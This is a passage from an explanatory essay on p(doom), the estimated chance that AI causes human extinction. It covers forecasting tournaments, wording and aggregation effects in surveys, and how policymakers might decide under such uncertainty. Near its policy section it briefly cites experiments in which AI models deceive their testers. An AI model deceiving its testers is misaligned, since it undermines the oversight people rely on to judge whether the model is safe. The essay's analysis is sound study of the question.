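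Human forecasters have also made predictions about smaller disasters. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as usual. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or something less tangible such as the collapse of democratic norms. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of reaching 2030 without any of these catastrophes would be below 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%. The risks surely aren't independent, so reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would count against the experts' estimates but not refute them.

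People may not agree on whether a disaster counts, though. One Samotsvety forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths from AI if it arrives, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Together these imply a 40% chance of a million deaths (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%), a bold forecast that could look wrong within a decade. But the figures include wars fought with AI, and someone asks in another comment on the page whether wars caused by AI should count as AI deaths. If a million people die in a war in which both sides use AI to choose their targets, forecasters who gave high probabilities and those who gave low ones may both claim to have been right.

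The larger difficulty is that a good record of forecasting small disasters barely tests a forecaster's estimate of human extinction. Suppose two forecasters both expect about ten AI disasters by 2040 that each kill at least a thousand people. One thinks each disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of growing until it kills everyone, and the other thinks 1 in 100,000. Their estimates of doom from this cause are about 10% and 0.01%. If ten such disasters happen and people contain all of them, both forecasters will have excellent scores. The evidence will favour the second only slightly, because the first also gave humanity about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of surviving all ten.

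## Why do the estimates differ so much, and why do they move with the wording?

We can't yet judge from outcomes whose p(doom) is better, but argument might still narrow the disagreement. If a forecaster is worried only because she has overlooked something, someone who disagrees can point it out. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this on a large scale in 2022 with the XPT, which paid experts and superforecasters to persuade each other about the risk of human extinction. Four months later, they disagreed almost as much as before.

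### Four months of paid argument

About 500 people applied to take part as experts, and research assistants checked their publications and work history. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger, the institute's research director, said these experts were a convenience sample of people willing to give up four months, so their estimates may not represent those of experts in general.

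*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process. Participants first made private forecasts, then argued in teams on an online platform. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. The institute also set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accuracy on the short-run questions.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly. For the long-run questions, the institute used reciprocal scoring but also asked participants for their own beliefs, which earned no reward. Most of the published estimates are these unrewarded beliefs, so participants could not earn more by moving them towards the crowd's estimates.

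The median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction were as follows.

| By the year | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Estimates varied even more within each group than between the two groups. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less for 2100, and a quarter gave 12% or more. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

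The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the experts' median probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6%, while the superforecasters' was 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. The groups were proportionally much closer on the less extreme event, with the experts' median about twice the superforecasters' rather than six times.

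### Why so few people changed their minds

Between the private forecasts and the end of the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

Persuasion may not explain even this small change. According to a comment under the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts left early, their group's median would fall even if nobody changed their mind. Karger adds that the news at the time could also have made the experts less worried.

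The arguments varied in quality. Karger recalls an expert who based a forecast on Toby Ord's book and a superforecaster who answered that the book was just one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion went no further. Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. He described his teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames".

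*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out whether better conversations would bring people closer to agreement. It brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thinks most of them came to understand the other side's arguments, but they changed their estimates very little. He sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have made them agree.

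Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain the gap either. In this study, the answer to even the best near-term question would have narrowed it by only about one point. The two groups also agreed that AI would become very powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100.

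They also nearly agreed about the next 1,000 years. The worried group gave a 40% chance to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction by AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.7% would fall before 2100, 27 times the 0.1% they gave for that period. Part of the difference arises because the longer-term question also counted cases in which AI halves the population and makes life much worse for the survivors. But the sceptics must also expect much of the danger to come after 2100. Many people who say that AI won't destroy us this century may therefore have little confidence that it never will.

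### Five percent or one in fifteen million

The institute also asked 912 college graduates the extinction questions. When it asked for percentages, their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger at first wondered whether he had learned anything from the tournament that he wouldn't have learned from a survey of random people on the internet.

The institute then surveyed the same people again and showed them a list of ten events with their probabilities, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning during a person's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). This time, respondents expressed each risk as "1 in X" and chose X themselves.

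| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

These answers can't both express the same degree of belief. If humanity could replace the risk from AI with a single draw from an urn where one ball in 1,000 is red and red means doom, someone who puts the AI risk at 1 in 20 should choose the draw, and someone who puts it at 1 in 15 million should refuse.

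The survey doesn't show how much of the drop came from the "1 in X" format, because the institute added the examples at the same time. A commenter on the announcement thought the format alone would have a large effect, because people usually see percentages in settings like elections, where most figures lie between 5% and 95%, and "1 in X" in settings like lotteries. Someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" might write 1% in one format and 1 in a million in the other. Another commenter, who expected the examples to matter more, suggested separating the two effects by giving one group the rare examples as percentages and another group common examples as "1 in X", such as a die landing on five (1 in 6).

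The examples had some effect. When the institute repeated the survey without the rarest ones, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have had no number in mind and only meant that extinction by AI was less likely than anything else listed. If so, 1 in 30 million measures their credence no better than 2% does.

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought experts and superforecasters wouldn't change their answers as much, because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Karger said in 2024 that the institute hadn't tested this. Even a much smaller effect could matter a great deal. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' 3% by a factor of 10,000, the estimates would be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, leaving the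 experts slightly less worried than the superforecasters.

Intelligent people who work with risk can find small percentages difficult too. Karger's example is Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. When she was asked for her p(doom) on a *New York Times* podcast, she said she had to be an optimist and then gave about 15%.

The institute has since worked on better ways to ask about rare events, using questions with known answers. Karger demonstrated one method, giving people a reference probability, on Rodriguez. He asked her for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her answer to 1 in 70,000, which was closer to the correct figure of around 1 in 50,000.

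In 2024 Karger said that an experiment led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov had found that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. The experiment had only a few hundred participants at that point, and Karger wasn't sure the result would last. There is also no way to look up the right answer for AI, as Karger could for stings. He hopes to approach such questions gradually, for example by asking how likely lightning will be to kill a person in fifty years, when technology may have changed the risk.

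### What AI researchers answer, and who answers

AI researchers' estimates also depend on the question, though far less. In its 2023 survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences, the research group AI Impacts gave three versions of its question about extinction to different respondents. The first version was about future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

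| Version | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

The third event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable, but its median estimate was twice as high. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Rounding could also explain part of the difference. Many people answer 5% or 10%, so a few respondents can move the median between them. The means differ much less.

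The same survey's questions about timing showed a larger wording effect. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain unless respondents pictured something different for each question.

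AI Impacts has also asked researchers to divide 100% among several outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. Someone who thinks extinction has a one-in-a-million chance would have to enter 0.0001% and make the other numbers add up to 99.9999%, so she would probably round to 0% or 1%.

AI Impacts ran a later survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median answer was reportedly 10%, with a quarter of the answers at or below 1% and a quarter at or above 25%. One version of the question had already produced a median of 10% in 2023, so the new figure doesn't show that researchers' p(doom) has doubled since then. Only a comparison of answers to the same wording can show a change.

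Surveys like these also have low response rates, about 15% in 2023. The results will overstate researchers' concern if worried researchers are more likely to respond. Suppose AI Impacts writes to 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom are seriously worried about extinction. If 60 of them and 90 of the others reply, the response rate is 15%, and 40% of the respondents are worried, although only 20% of the 1,000 are. The results could equally understate concern, for example if worried researchers are too busy with safety work to fill in a questionnaire.

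A larger survey with the same response rate would have the same problem. Survey organisers can reduce it by paying respondents and by not mentioning danger in the invitation. They can also keep contacting a random sample of non-respondents until most reply, then check whether their answers differ from the original respondents'. Comparing respondents and non-respondents by country or seniority helps less, because people of the same rank in the same country can have very different views on AI.

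### A panel that predicts its own votes

In 2026, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of experts, gave a probability of 2% on a question about AI killing at least a tenth of humanity. Surveying the same people regularly avoids some of the problems of comparing separate surveys, but the results still depend on the questions.

Critics objected to another of the panel's questions, which described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 but offered no slower option. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and could produce a song as good as a major record label's. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to pick the closest scenario, so those who expected slower progress could choose the slow one. He added that some people thought AI had already reached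 that scenario. Still, someone who sees three scenarios may assume the middle one is a sensible guess.

The question also asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The institute first reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. Suppose one panellist is certain that progress will be ambiguous but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid, so she answers 23%. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. If she reports the average share she expects, she also answers 23%, but only this second panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording in its report. The criticism doesn't apply to a question that asks directly for the chance of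 a catastrophe.

### Three answers and three averages

A survey's headline also depends on how the organisers combine the answers. Suppose three people give 0.1%, 1% and 50%. The mean is 17% and the median is 1%. A third method uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The three people's odds are about 0.001, 0.0101 and 1. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives the geometric mean:

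(0.001 × 0.0101 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0216

Odds of 0.0216 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 2%. A newspaper could therefore report that the group puts the risk at 1%, 2% or 17%, and each figure would correctly summarize the same answers.

The mean makes sense if a listener thinks one of the three people has judged the evidence well but doesn't know which one. Each then has a one-in-three chance of being that person, so the risk she should act on is 17%. The median limits the effect of a single person who exaggerates, but it would stay at 1% whether the most worried person said 2% or 99%.

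An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether people update before or after their estimates are combined. Suppose the three people all learn something that is ten times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. Each person's odds rise tenfold, and so does the geometric mean, from about 2% to 18% as a probability. The ordinary mean gives 34% if they update first, but 67% if their old estimates are averaged first.

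However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny estimates. If the first person says one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the mean stays at 17%, while the geometric mean drops from about 2% to 0.02%. If anyone says zero, as some participants in the XPT did, the geometric mean becomes zero, even though those people probably just rounded down.

The choice between mean and median also matters in real surveys. In 2023, AI researchers' mean estimate of the probability of human extinction or disempowerment was about one in six, while their median was one in twenty, because a minority gave very high figures.

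### Where the differences come from

In the XPT, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. This may be because people differ in how well they expect humanity to cope with danger in general. Someone who thinks governments usually react in time will be less worried about all three. The dangers are also connected, because AI could help someone make a virus, so the correlation doesn't prove that general outlook is responsible. But it fits the follow-up study, in which differences in outlook seemed to matter more than any particular fact about AI.

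Selection is another likely cause. People who consider extinction by AI absurd rarely spend their careers studying it. At one meeting, 59 people who work on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction by 2100, far above the XPT experts' 6%. Many sceptics, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, are also missing from the published numbers because they think giving a p(doom) is a mistake.

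The XPT recruited partly from people already worried about AI. Its call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken AI risk seriously. According to a comment on the institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter suspected that the tournament attracted experts who were unusually open to strange ideas, since most experts would never spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world. He suggested recruiting academics from unrelated fields for comparison, which would be a good test.

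The estimates for nuclear war are some evidence that effective altruism doesn't explain the whole gap. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction by nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%, and the ratio for AI is almost the same. Yet people in effective altruism tend to consider nuclear war much less likely to cause extinction than AI, and Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1% over a century. Experts may generally overrate the dangers they study. It is equally possible that superforecasters underrate extreme events, because they earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two, and drastic changes are rare over such short periods.

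Some people may also choose a number for the impression it makes, either a high one to show that they take the danger seriously or a low one to show that they haven't fallen for the hype. The XPT's organisers found that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They suggested that people look for evidence to support their existing views when they no longer risk an embarrassing result. That is plausible, but people who sincerely expected AI to become dangerous only after 2050 would give the same pattern of forecasts. Signalling to the public can't be the main cause of the spread, because XPT participants disagreed enormously even when they used anonymous usernames.

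Finally, forecasters may anchor on published estimates. The organisers gave XPT participants background material that included earlier experts' figures, and at least one expert openly relied on Ord's. Anchoring on the same number should bring estimates closer together, so it can better explain why many lie near 10% than why they range from one in a billion to near certainty. Different groups might also anchor on different numbers. Pressure to agree with teammates is a poor explanation for the gap between experts and superforecasters, because the experts' private forecasts were already twelve times the superforecasters' before the teams began to talk.

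### Too high or too low?

The strongest reason to think that stated estimates are too high is that people find it hard to express tiny probabilities. Someone who feels that extinction is very unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest number she normally uses, even if one in a million would fit her view just as well. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* discusses evidence that people are oversensitive to rare events when they estimate probabilities, but give them too little weight when they make repeated choices. A p(doom) is an estimate, so this oversensitivity would tend to inflate it. But those findings concern events that recur, and people may misjudge an event that has never happened in a different way. The estimates people hear are even more likely to be too high if they come mainly from those who work on the danger.

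There are also good reasons to suspect the numbers are too low. Both groups in the XPT underestimated AI progress, and if powerful AI arrives sooner than they expected, there will be less time to make it safe. Forecasters who have learned that most dramatic predictions fail may be too quick to doubt this one. Some worried people probably also give lower figures than they believe, to avoid sounding like cranks.

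A commenter on the institute's announcement noticed that several of the forecasters with the best records, including the Samotsvety team, gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. He admitted that the sample was very small and that he might have noticed the pattern because he shared their view.

The second set of answers in the "1 in X" result could be far too low just as easily as the first could be inflated, though people often use the result as evidence of inflation. A person who sees a list that goes down to 1 in 10 million may think that a serious answer has to be tiny. The survey does show that most respondents had no stable number in mind, which casts equal doubt on the 2% and the 1 in 30 million.

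### What should an outsider believe?

Philosophers have studied how people should respond when someone equally well informed disagrees with them. In an example from David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident, because each has as much reason to think she made the mistake as to think her friend did. Thomas Kelly objects that if one of them reasoned correctly, she has better support for her answer and needn't give both answers equal weight.

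An outsider to the argument about AI usually can't tell who has reasoned correctly, and there is no calculator to settle it. If she trusts the worried and sceptical groups in the follow-up study equally, and treats the question as one of which group to believe, her credence should be the mean of 25% and 0.1%, or about 12.5%. If she thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the worried group is the one to believe, she gets

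0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 2.6%

To get below 1%, she would have to be more than 96% sure that she should believe the sceptics. Few outsiders can justify that much confidence in either side of a dispute that well-informed people couldn't settle in 50 hours or more.

A weakness of this reasoning is that if every confident pessimist deserves some weight, anyone can raise the average by announcing 99%. The outsider therefore has to decide how much to trust people, based on their knowledge, record and arguments, before she looks at their numbers. She should also remember that the institute chose the 22 participants because they disagreed so strongly. If she instead trusts the XPT's AI experts and its superforecasters equally, the mean of their medians, 3% and 0.38%, is about 1.7%.

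Counting how many people agree can overstate the evidence for an estimate. Twenty experts who have read the same books and talked to each other may be repeating one argument, so the twentieth adds very little to the first. The same is true of superforecasters who all start from the observation that humanity has survived so far. Agreement is much better evidence when people reach similar estimates through different reasoning.

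She can check whether the wording affected her number by writing it in another form. If she is happy with 2% but thinks 1 in 50 sounds absurdly high, she hasn't settled on a credence yet. Comparing the risk with common and rare events whose probabilities she knows should help her find one.

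## What can listeners and policymakers do with such a number?

Most people hear a p(doom) once, from a stranger with an impressive job, and never compare it with lightning deaths or rewrite it as "1 in X". When Hinton told *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of over 10% was not unreasonable, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that hardly anyone asked where such figures came from, because people assume that the makers of a technology know best what it will do.

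### A number from an expert

The expert probabilities people mostly encounter, in rain forecasts, surgery odds and opinion polls, come from well-understood procedures. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, argues that listeners therefore assume there is a procedure behind a p(doom) too. People used to Bayesian reasoning take a researcher's "20%" to mean roughly that doom is unlikely but far from impossible, while to most other people it sounds like the result of a calculation. Valentine imagines a financial adviser who tells a client that her portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if 0.05% was the adviser's honest credence.

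Some listeners did take the number to be the result of a calculation. Winnerman (2026), in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy*, told readers that the people racing to build superintelligence "have already calculated the odds" that it destroys humanity. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the 10% "a hunch with a percent sign". She pointed out that the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a century of safety records, while a p(doom) rests only on the speaker's reputation.

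The reputation may also be for the wrong kind of knowledge. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) notes that Hubinger graduated in 2019 and that epidemiologists in the COVID pandemic at least had earlier outbreaks to study. Alignment researchers know a lot about whether AI systems do what people intend, but the chance of extinction also depends on biology, infrastructure and how governments react. Gold doubts that these researchers know much about those subjects.

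These critics are right that many listeners overestimate the evidence behind the number, but that doesn't make the number too high. When the client learns that her adviser guessed, she should worry more about her portfolio, because she no longer has a good reason to think it is safe. Similarly, someone who learns that 10% is a guess should give it less weight and move back toward her earlier estimate, which could be higher or lower.

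Listeners can also read too little into a number. Lina Khan bewildered experts when she put the probability of doom at 15% and presented it as optimism. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that they would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling anyone a techno-optimist. They think experts are turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers and policymakers are turning those numbers back into vague fears, so everyone should skip the numbers. But if Khan had only called herself optimistic, nobody would have noticed how different her optimism was from theirs.

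### Unlikely, or five percent?

Leaving out the number also causes a problem, because words like "unlikely" cover a wide range of probabilities. Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* gives the example of a team of experts who study whether people can land on Mars by 2050. If the team's leader calls a landing "unlikely", a space agency can't tell whether she means 5% or 25%, though it might plan differently for each. She could say "very unlikely", but that would also describe a trip to Pluto by 2050, or one to the Andromeda galaxy, which would require overturning known physics. Percentages give her a hundred terms whose order everyone knows.

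American intelligence officers discovered this problem in 1951, when they wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". An official at the State Department asked Sherman Kent, who oversaw the report, what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the official because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

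Defining probability words in advance does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" for one below 10%. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues reported that people who read sentences from the panel's reports, with the definitions available, still interpreted both phrases as probabilities much closer to 50%. Their interpretations were closer to the intended ones when the numbers appeared next to the words in each sentence.

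Officials sometimes defend vague words by saying that numbers would make people overconfident. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this in experiments with national security professionals. Those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who read words, and more interested in gathering information first. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the least accurate. This suggests that overconfidence is more of a concern for people who estimate a p(doom) than for people who read one.

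Numbers can be ambiguous too. In 2005 the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. It means that rain falls on about 30% of the days with such a forecast, but most people chose that answer only in New York. Many of the Europeans thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the region. People misread even this familiar number, so a speaker who says "10%" can't assume that listeners will know what it means.

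### Reasons the public can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor object most to governments acting on these numbers. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to justify them, because nobody has to accept them. But a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it shouldn't base restrictions on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a restriction is based on a forecast, the forecaster has to provide the explanation. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly for anyone to download and adapt. A small company that relies on such models would want to know why it has to give them up, and "an expert put the risk at 10%" is a poor answer if the expert can't explain why the figure is 10% rather than 0.1%.

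When they republished the essay in the autumn of 2026, they added an introduction that addresses it to the people who receive p(doom) estimates, especially policymakers. They want policymakers to recognize that, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast they see, these numbers come from a method nobody has validated. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, or expect them to stop giving estimates.

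This is a strong argument against a law whose only justification is somebody's p(doom). But a government could also cite the attack on Hugging Face, or experiments in which models deceive their testers, and the public could examine that evidence and argue about whether it justifies a ban. The principle is also too strict if applied literally. Reasonable scientists often disagree about whether a chemical is dangerous at low doses, and a government that had to wait for them to agree would restrict very few chemicals.

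### Who has to prove what?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to do something about AI, but to reject restrictions on its development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader on Normal Tech, where the essay appeared, asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Another added that anyone who chooses priorities implies a view of what is likely, even if that person claims to be uncertain. For instance, a government that spends nothing on defence against aliens has in effect judged that aliens are very unlikely to come. Someone who opposes all limits on AI because p(doom) is unknowable is likewise acting as if it were low, or as if limits wouldn't reduce it.

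Uncertainty isn't an argument for restrictions either. A third reader pointed out that restricting AI could mean missing enormous benefits, which people can't estimate much better than they can the danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor defend their position most directly in a footnote. They discuss several reasons why forecasters may overestimate the risk and set aside the reasons why forecasters may underestimate it. They explain that people use high estimates to justify taking away freedoms, and "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric".

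They may be right that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has to make the case for it. But a burden of proof determines how strong the case has to be, not which evidence counts. A criminal jury can convict only if it has no reasonable doubt of the defendant's guilt, but the prosecution should still be allowed to explain why a witness might be holding back if the defence can explain why he might be exaggerating. Similarly, a legislature could demand very good evidence before it bans anything and still want to know whether the forecasts it has seen are too low.

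Liberal governments also sometimes put the burden of proof on the side that opposes a restriction. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, because patients would bear most of the harm if the company were wrong. People who think of advanced AI as an experiment on everyone want the same rule for AI companies. A drug company can run a trial with a few thousand patients, but no trial could show that a superintelligence won't kill everyone, so a strict version of the rule would amount to a permanent ban. A government that didn't want a ban would have to accept weaker evidence and decide how weak it could be.

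### When the exact number doesn't matter

A policymaker often doesn't need to know whether p(doom) is 2% or 17%. Suppose a policy costs $1 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk, whatever the risk is. Suppose also that the loss of humanity is worth $8,000 trillion, which is $1 million for each of 8 billion people and nothing for future generations. All three values are assumptions for the sake of the example. If p is the probability of doom without the policy, the policy prevents an expected loss of

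0.1 × p × $8,000 trillion = p × $800 trillion

This exceeds the policy's $1 trillion cost if p is above 1/800, or 0.125%. The policy prevents an expected loss of $16 trillion if p is 2%, and $136 trillion if p is 17%. Two officials with these estimates should both adopt it, and have no practical reason to argue about which estimate is right.

They would have a reason to argue about a much more drastic policy. Suppose strict worldwide limits on AI would halve the risk but cost $300 trillion, about two and a half years of world economic output. The limits would be worth the cost only if p is above 7.5%.

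| p(doom) | Net gain from the $1 trillion policy | Net gain from the $300 trillion policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | –$0.92 trillion | –$299.6 trillion |
| 2% | +$15 trillion | –$220 trillion |
| 10% | +$79 trillion | +$100 trillion |
| 17% | +$135 trillion | +$380 trillion |

The other assumptions matter as much as p(doom). If the cheap policy removed only a thousandth of the risk instead of a tenth, it would be worth adopting only if p(doom) were above 12.5%. If it had a 60% chance of reducing the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of increasing it by a tenth, the expected reduction would be 2% of the risk, and the threshold would rise from 0.125% to 0.625%. A policy that increases the risk on average isn't worth adopting at any p(doom).

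Some calculations don't use p(doom). The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then left pure mathematics to work on AI safety, has founded an institute for mathematicians who want to do the same. Gowers, who is on its advisory panel, reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, because a thousandth of a 10% risk would be only about 800,000 lives. The result is the same whether the risk falls from 10% to 9.9% or from 2% to 1.9%, but it depends on mathematicians being able to achieve such a reduction, which is no easier to estimate than p(doom).

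Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of reasoning for dangers with better evidence. Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* cites a 2019 report, published shortly before COVID, that warned a pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world's economy. Adequate preparation would have cost most countries $1–2 per person per year. For the whole world, that is at most about $15 billion a year, against an economic loss of over $4 trillion. Even ignoring the deaths, preparation would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of such a pandemic by about a third of a percentage point. Earlier pandemics help us judge whether that is realistic.

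For AI, they recommend policies that are helpful on balance even if the existential risk is negligible. This is attractive where such policies exist, and better computer security is an obvious candidate. But requiring every policy to meet this standard amounts to assuming that p(doom) is zero. It would rule out the $1 trillion policy if it had no other benefits, even though its expected benefit exceeds its cost at any p(doom) above 0.125%.

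Most real policies would also prevent smaller disasters. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that extinction is the wrong standard for AI safety. It notes that RAND, an American research organization, ruled out extinction by nuclear war only because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, though a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. By the values above, the deaths of one billion people would be a loss of $1,000 trillion, so a $1 trillion policy that cut the risk of such a disaster by a tenth would be worth its cost if the risk was above 1%.

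Even an accurate p(doom) wouldn't be enough for a government to choose a policy. Harford recalls a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast demand for computing power. They hadn't considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles, so even a correct forecast wouldn't have helped the company. He asks whether exchanging p(doom) estimates starts the serious conversation about AI or helps people avoid it. That depends on whether they go on to ask each other the reasons for their estimates.

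### Deciding with a range

Many policymakers will end up with a range for p(doom). The economist Manski argues that analysts who can't predict what a policy will do should report an interval instead of pretending to be certain. But if the interval runs from 0.01% to 10%, the $1 trillion policy is a waste of money at one end and a bargain at the other. A policymaker then needs a rule for making decisions with a range, and Manski's book *Policy in an Uncertain World* compares several.

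One rule, which economists call maximin, is to choose the option with the best worst case. Here the worst case is that p is 10%. The expected loss is then $800 trillion with no policy, $721 trillion with the cheap policy (including its cost), and $700 trillion with the drastic one. Under this rule, either policy is better than doing nothing.

Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse off she is than if she had known p. If she adopts the drastic policy and p is only 0.01%, she wastes almost $300 trillion. If she rejects it and p is 10%, she misses a gain of $100 trillion, so under this rule she would reject it. She would still adopt the cheap policy, because her maximum regret is less than $1 trillion if she adopts it and $79 trillion if she rejects it.

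She could also average over the range. If she gives both ends equal weight, the cheap policy has an expected gain of $39 trillion and the drastic one an expected loss of about $100 trillion.

| Rule | $1 trillion policy | $300 trillion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Best worst case (maximin) | adopt | adopt |
| Smallest maximum regret | adopt | reject |
| Average with equal weights | adopt | reject |

The equal weights are arbitrary, but they hardly matter for the cheap policy. She should adopt it if she thinks there is more than about a 1.2% chance that the right figure is 10% rather than 0.01%. The range alone doesn't determine whether she should adopt the policy, but almost any opinion about which end is more plausible does.

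If a policymaker plans for the worst case, her decision depends on which cases she includes. If the cheap policy could also backfire and raise the risk by a tenth, the worst case is that she adopts it, it backfires, and p is 10%. The expected loss is then $881 trillion, so she should reject the policy under this rule. Minimax regret also narrowly favors rejecting it, because her largest regret would be $81 trillion if she adopted it and $79 trillion if she didn't. People can therefore use worst-case planning to argue for restricting AI or for leaving it alone, depending on which disasters they include.

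A policymaker can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a mix of options instead of just one. Manski imagines a deadly disease that has infected everyone and two treatments, one of which works. Nobody knows which one, and taking both is fatal. Giving everyone the same treatment might kill the whole population, but giving each treatment to half the people guarantees that half survive. Countries can similarly try different rules on AI and learn from each other how those rules affect jobs or fraud. This doesn't work for extinction, because a superintelligence that one country fails to control could kill people in all the others.

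### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The $8,000 trillion counts only people who are alive now. Some philosophers would also count everyone who could be born later if humanity survives. With 100 trillion future people at $1 million each, the $1 trillion policy would be worth its cost if p was above one in ten million, and with enough future people, any p above zero would justify it.

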